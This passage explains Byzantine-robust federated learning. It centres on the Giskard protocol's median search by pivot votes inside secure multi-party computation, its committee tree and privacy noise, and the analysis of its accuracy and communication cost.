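This requirement is too strict for large models. Suppose three clients send (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any one of them may be Byzantine. The result must lie on the line segment between the two honest updates. Since any two of the three could be the honest ones, the result would have to lie on all three sides of a triangle, and no point does. With d parameters, n must exceed (d + 1)f to tolerate f Byzantine clients. The network with 1,663,370 parameters would need 1,663,372 clients to tolerate one.

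Box validity requires only that each parameter of the result lie between the smallest and largest honest values for that parameter. The median satisfies this whenever most clients are honest, but its small errors in individual parameters still add up.

Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, proposed using the smallest ball that contains all honest updates. Requiring the result to lie inside this ball is almost as restrictive as convex validity. But if the ball may grow by a constant factor c, an honest majority is enough. With a server, the best rule achieves c below √2 but must examine every group of n − f updates. A box guarantees only c = √d, about 1,290 for the same network.

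*Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs no server. It tolerates any Byzantine fraction below one third with c = √6 (about 2.45), and each round multiplies the radius of the honest clients' values by at most 0.87. A thousandfold reduction therefore takes up to 49 rounds. Melnyk's algorithm needs 20 rounds and satisfies convex validity, but it tolerates far fewer Byzantine clients when d is large.

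A constant c can still be a weak guarantee, because honest updates to a large model can lie far apart, which makes the ball large even before it grows. In all of these algorithms, the clients also read one another's updates, so they have no privacy.

### A median from yes-or-no questions

Touat and colleagues find the median of each parameter through repeated votes, which avoids sorting or comparing hidden numbers. In each round, every client receives a number called the pivot and votes on whether its own value is at most the pivot. If a majority votes yes, the median is at or below the pivot; otherwise, it is above. The next pivot is the midpoint of the remaining interval.

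Suppose four honest clients hold −3, 1, 2 and 5, a liar claims to hold 8, and all values lie between −8 and 8. Three yes votes make a majority.

| Pivot | Clients that answer yes | Count | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 1 | above 0, up to 8 |
| 4 | −3, 1, 2 | 3 | above 0, up to 4 |
| 2 | −3, 1, 2 | 3 | above 0, up to 2 |
| 1 | −3, 1 | 2 | above 1, up to 2 |

The result is the midpoint of the last interval, 1.5. The exact median is 2 and the honest mean is 1.25.

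The first pivot is always 0, so the first question amounts to a sign vote like the one in signSGD. The later questions recover the size of the median, which signSGD discards.

Each client compares its value with the pivot on its own device, which takes almost no computation. Only the answers, 1 for yes and 0 for no, enter the multi-party computation, which just has to add them up.

As in TierSecAgg, a dishonest client could gain extra votes by sharing a 3 instead of a 1. Giskard prevents this with one multiplication. The parties that hold the shares of an answer b compute b(1 − b) and reveal the result, which is zero only if b is 0 or 1. For a 3, the result is 3 × (−2) = −6, so they replace the answer with a 0. An honest answer gives zero whether it is 0 or 1, so the result doesn't reveal which it was.

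A liar can therefore change each count by at most one. Even if its answers are not consistent with any real number, the result falls at most half the last interval's width outside the range between the second and third honest values, 1 and 2. If the liar in the example always says yes, the counts become 2, 4, 4 and 3, the last interval runs from 0 to 1, and the result is 0.5.

For whole updates, Touat and colleagues prove that the result M satisfies

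‖M − m_S‖² ≤ 2κ₀ · v_S + dq²/2, where κ₀ = (n − f)/(⌈n/2⌉ − f)

As before, m_S and v_S are the mean and variance of the honest updates. The width of the last interval is q, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. With ten Byzantine clients among 100, κ₀ is 90/40 = 2.25, so the factor multiplying the variance is 4.5, compared with the floor of 0.125.

The second term comes from stopping the search early. Ten questions reduce the range from −1 to 1 to an interval about 0.002 wide, so each parameter can be off by 0.001. Over 1.66 million parameters, the total error can have a length of up to 1.3, which may exceed the length of the update. Each further question halves the error. Clients can also start from a narrower range, but they have to choose it before they know one another's values.

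### Which rules suit multi-party computation

The same approach works for other rules that meet three requirements. First, the protocol must summarise the updates in a few rounds of questions, and the summaries must stay short when groups combine them. Second, checking that each contribution is allowed must take little computation, and the rule must stay robust whatever allowed contributions the liars choose. Third, the calculation should consist mostly of additions. Touat and colleagues assess existing rules as follows.

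| Rule | Short summaries, few rounds | Cheap to check | Mostly additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign vote | yes | yes | yes |
| Giskard's median | yes | yes | yes |
| CAF | yes | yes | no |
| SMEA | no | yes | no |
| Geometric median | yes | no | no |
| Krum | no | no | no |
| Median or trimmed mean by sorting | no | no | no |

Plain averaging is easy to compute this way but is not robust. Among the more accurate rules, CAF comes closest to passing every test, but it fails the third because its repeated filtering takes many multiplications of hidden numbers. The median appears twice in the table because the way the parties compute it matters.

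### A tree of committees

If every client shared its answers with every other client, the data each one handles would grow with n². Earlier systems gave the whole job to one random committee, but its members then have to check the answers of all n clients. Giskard spreads the work over many small committees arranged in a tree:

1. Each client splits its answers into secret shares for the members of one committee at the bottom of the tree.
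2. That committee checks the answers and adds up the valid ones, still in shared form.
3. It passes the sum to the committee above. Each member splits its share into new shares, from which the upper committee gets fresh shares of the same sum.
4. The committee at the top, the root, obtains shares of the total count. It adds noise, reveals the noisy count and chooses the next pivot.
5. The pivot travels back down the tree. A client accepts it if more than a quarter of the committee above sent the same number.

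All honest clients therefore receive the same result. They need Byzantine agreement only once, before training, to settle on a random seed that determines the committees.

The search works for any f below n/2, but the committees require f to stay below n/4. Suppose a committee has m members, up to τ of them Byzantine. Multiplying two shared numbers yields a polynomial of degree 2τ, as in BREA. Recovering it takes 2τ + 1 answers if all are correct, and correcting up to τ false answers takes another 2τ, so m must exceed 4τ. A random committee has about the same Byzantine fraction as the whole population, and it must be large enough that chance almost never raises this fraction to a quarter.

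Touat and colleagues aim for a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. By a standard estimate, the Chernoff bound, a single committee needs about 50 members to reach that if 1 percent of the clients are Byzantine, 300 at 10 percent and 3,800 at 20 percent.

The proof assumes that the attacker chose its clients before the committees were drawn. The committees then stay the same throughout training, so an attacker who could choose after the draw would need fewer clients. In a network of a million clients with a root committee of 300, taking over 75 members of that committee would void the guarantees.

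### Noise on the counts

Exact counts would show how the clients' values are distributed, and a change in one count could reveal a single client's answer. The root committee therefore adds noise before it reveals anything. Unlike local noise, this noise only has to hide one client's effect on a count, which is at most one vote. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 would make the count in the five-client example meaningless but would barely affect a count with 10,000 clients.

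However, every revealed count uses up some privacy. For a fixed total ε, the noise variance in each count is proportional to training rounds × parameters × questions per parameter. The table applies the paper's formula to 100 training rounds with 1.66 million parameters and ten questions per parameter, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Total ε | Standard deviation of the noise in each count | As a share of a million clients |
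|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 23,000 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 20% |

At ε = 10, the search can work despite the noise with a million clients, but with 10,000 the noise would exceed the largest possible count. Training can tolerate some errors from this noise because they are random and partly cancel over many rounds.

Dishonest contributions to the noise do not cancel out. No single party can be trusted to choose the noise, so each member of the root committee contributes a secret random number, and the committee checks only that it lies within a cap, B. A Byzantine member can always contribute the largest number allowed. The robustness theorem therefore subtracts B from the number of Byzantine clients the protocol can tolerate for every corrupted member the committee may have.

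This subtraction can remove the guarantee. In the example with ε = 10 and a root committee of 300, an honest member's number has a standard deviation of about 1,500. The privacy proof requires a cap that honest numbers practically never exceed, and the cap must be a power of two, which makes it 16,384. At a Byzantine fraction of 10 percent, about 30 members would be Byzantine, and together they could shift every count by about 490,000 out of a million, enough to reverse all but the most lopsided votes.

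### Accuracy without the cryptography

Touat and colleagues measured accuracy by running the median search on unencrypted updates, which shows how well the rule trains a model but does not test the committees. In the first set of tests, 25 of 100 clients were Byzantine, one more than the protocol allows. The attackers saw every honest update and tuned their attacks to the rule, although Giskard would hide those updates from them.

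The table shows the highest accuracy reached during training, in percent, at the lowest and highest levels of heterogeneity. In the most heterogeneous MNIST setting, about half of the clients had at least three quarters of their images from a single class.

| Data | Attack | Giskard's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, very different clients | *Fall of Empires* | 18 | 47 | 97 |
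| MNIST, very different clients | *A Little Is Enough* | 84 | 76 | 98 |
| MNIST, similar clients | *Fall of Empires* | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Fashion-MNIST, very different clients | *Fall of Empires* | 15 | 33 | 74 |
| Fashion-MNIST, similar clients | *Fall of Empires* | 77 | 78 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10, very different clients | *Fall of Empires* | 11 | 11 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, similar clients | *Fall of Empires* | 57 | 48 | 70 |

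When the clients' data were alike, the median lost little accuracy on the two simpler datasets. When the data differed strongly, its accuracy under *Fall of Empires* fell almost to the 10 percent expected from guessing. At the next lower level of heterogeneity, it reached 93 percent on MNIST, compared with 98 for CAF. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at or below 21 percent in all but the most uniform setting.

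Privacy noise reverses the ranking. Giskard's median was the most accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and ε in the tests against local noise mentioned under CafCor, which used EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. Under *Fall of Empires* at ε = 100, it reached 63.1 percent accuracy. With local noise, CAF reached 16.0 percent and the median 10 percent. When the attackers reversed the signs of their updates, Giskard's median stayed near 91 percent even at ε = 10.

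These tests support adding noise after aggregation, but ε = 100 guarantees almost no privacy, because it allows one client's data to make an outcome up to e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely. The comparison also used independent local noise rather than CafCor's correlated noise, which reduces accuracy less. The tests imitated Giskard's noise without running the root committee, so they did not cover Byzantine committee members who choose their noise to sway the count.

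### What a million clients would have to send

Touat and colleagues calculated the communication figures from a model. They implemented the building blocks, derived formulas for how many numbers each step sends and receives, and applied these formulas to networks of up to a million clients. The figures cover a single parameter and ten questions, and are for the client with the heaviest load, which serves on a committee at every level of the tree.

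When 10 percent of the clients are Byzantine, this client handles 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 clients and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. Its load therefore grows only about fivefold, while the load of a member of a single central committee grows about 572-fold. The total data sent across the network is slightly higher with Giskard than with one committee.

The advantage shrinks as the fraction of Byzantine clients grows. With a million clients, Giskard reduces the largest load 722-fold if 1 percent are Byzantine and about 310-fold if 5 percent are, from 45.3 terabytes to 146 gigabytes in the latter case. At 20 percent the reduction is only about 14-fold, from 44.4 to 3.09 petabytes, because each committee then needs thousands of members.

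At 10 percent, generating the noise accounts for almost 90 percent of the 1.99 terabytes that the worst-placed client handles. A client outside the root committee does not generate noise but may still handle about 210 gigabytes.

These figures, including Touat and colleagues' estimated running time of minutes to hours, are for a single parameter. Communication grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a network with 1.66 million parameters would require about 3.3 exabytes from the worst-placed client in every training round. At the one gigabit per second that they assume in their running-time estimate, the transfer would take over 800 years.

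Clients that serve on no committee would be overloaded too. A client sends each member of a committee of 300 150 numbers per answer so that the committee can check its shares. For ten answers on each of 1.66 million parameters, at eight bytes per number, that is about 6 terabytes per round, compared with 6.7 megabytes for an ordinary update. Giskard therefore scales to a million clients but not to a model with a million parameters. Touat and colleagues plan to study proofs that need no back-and-forth, which could reduce the communication.
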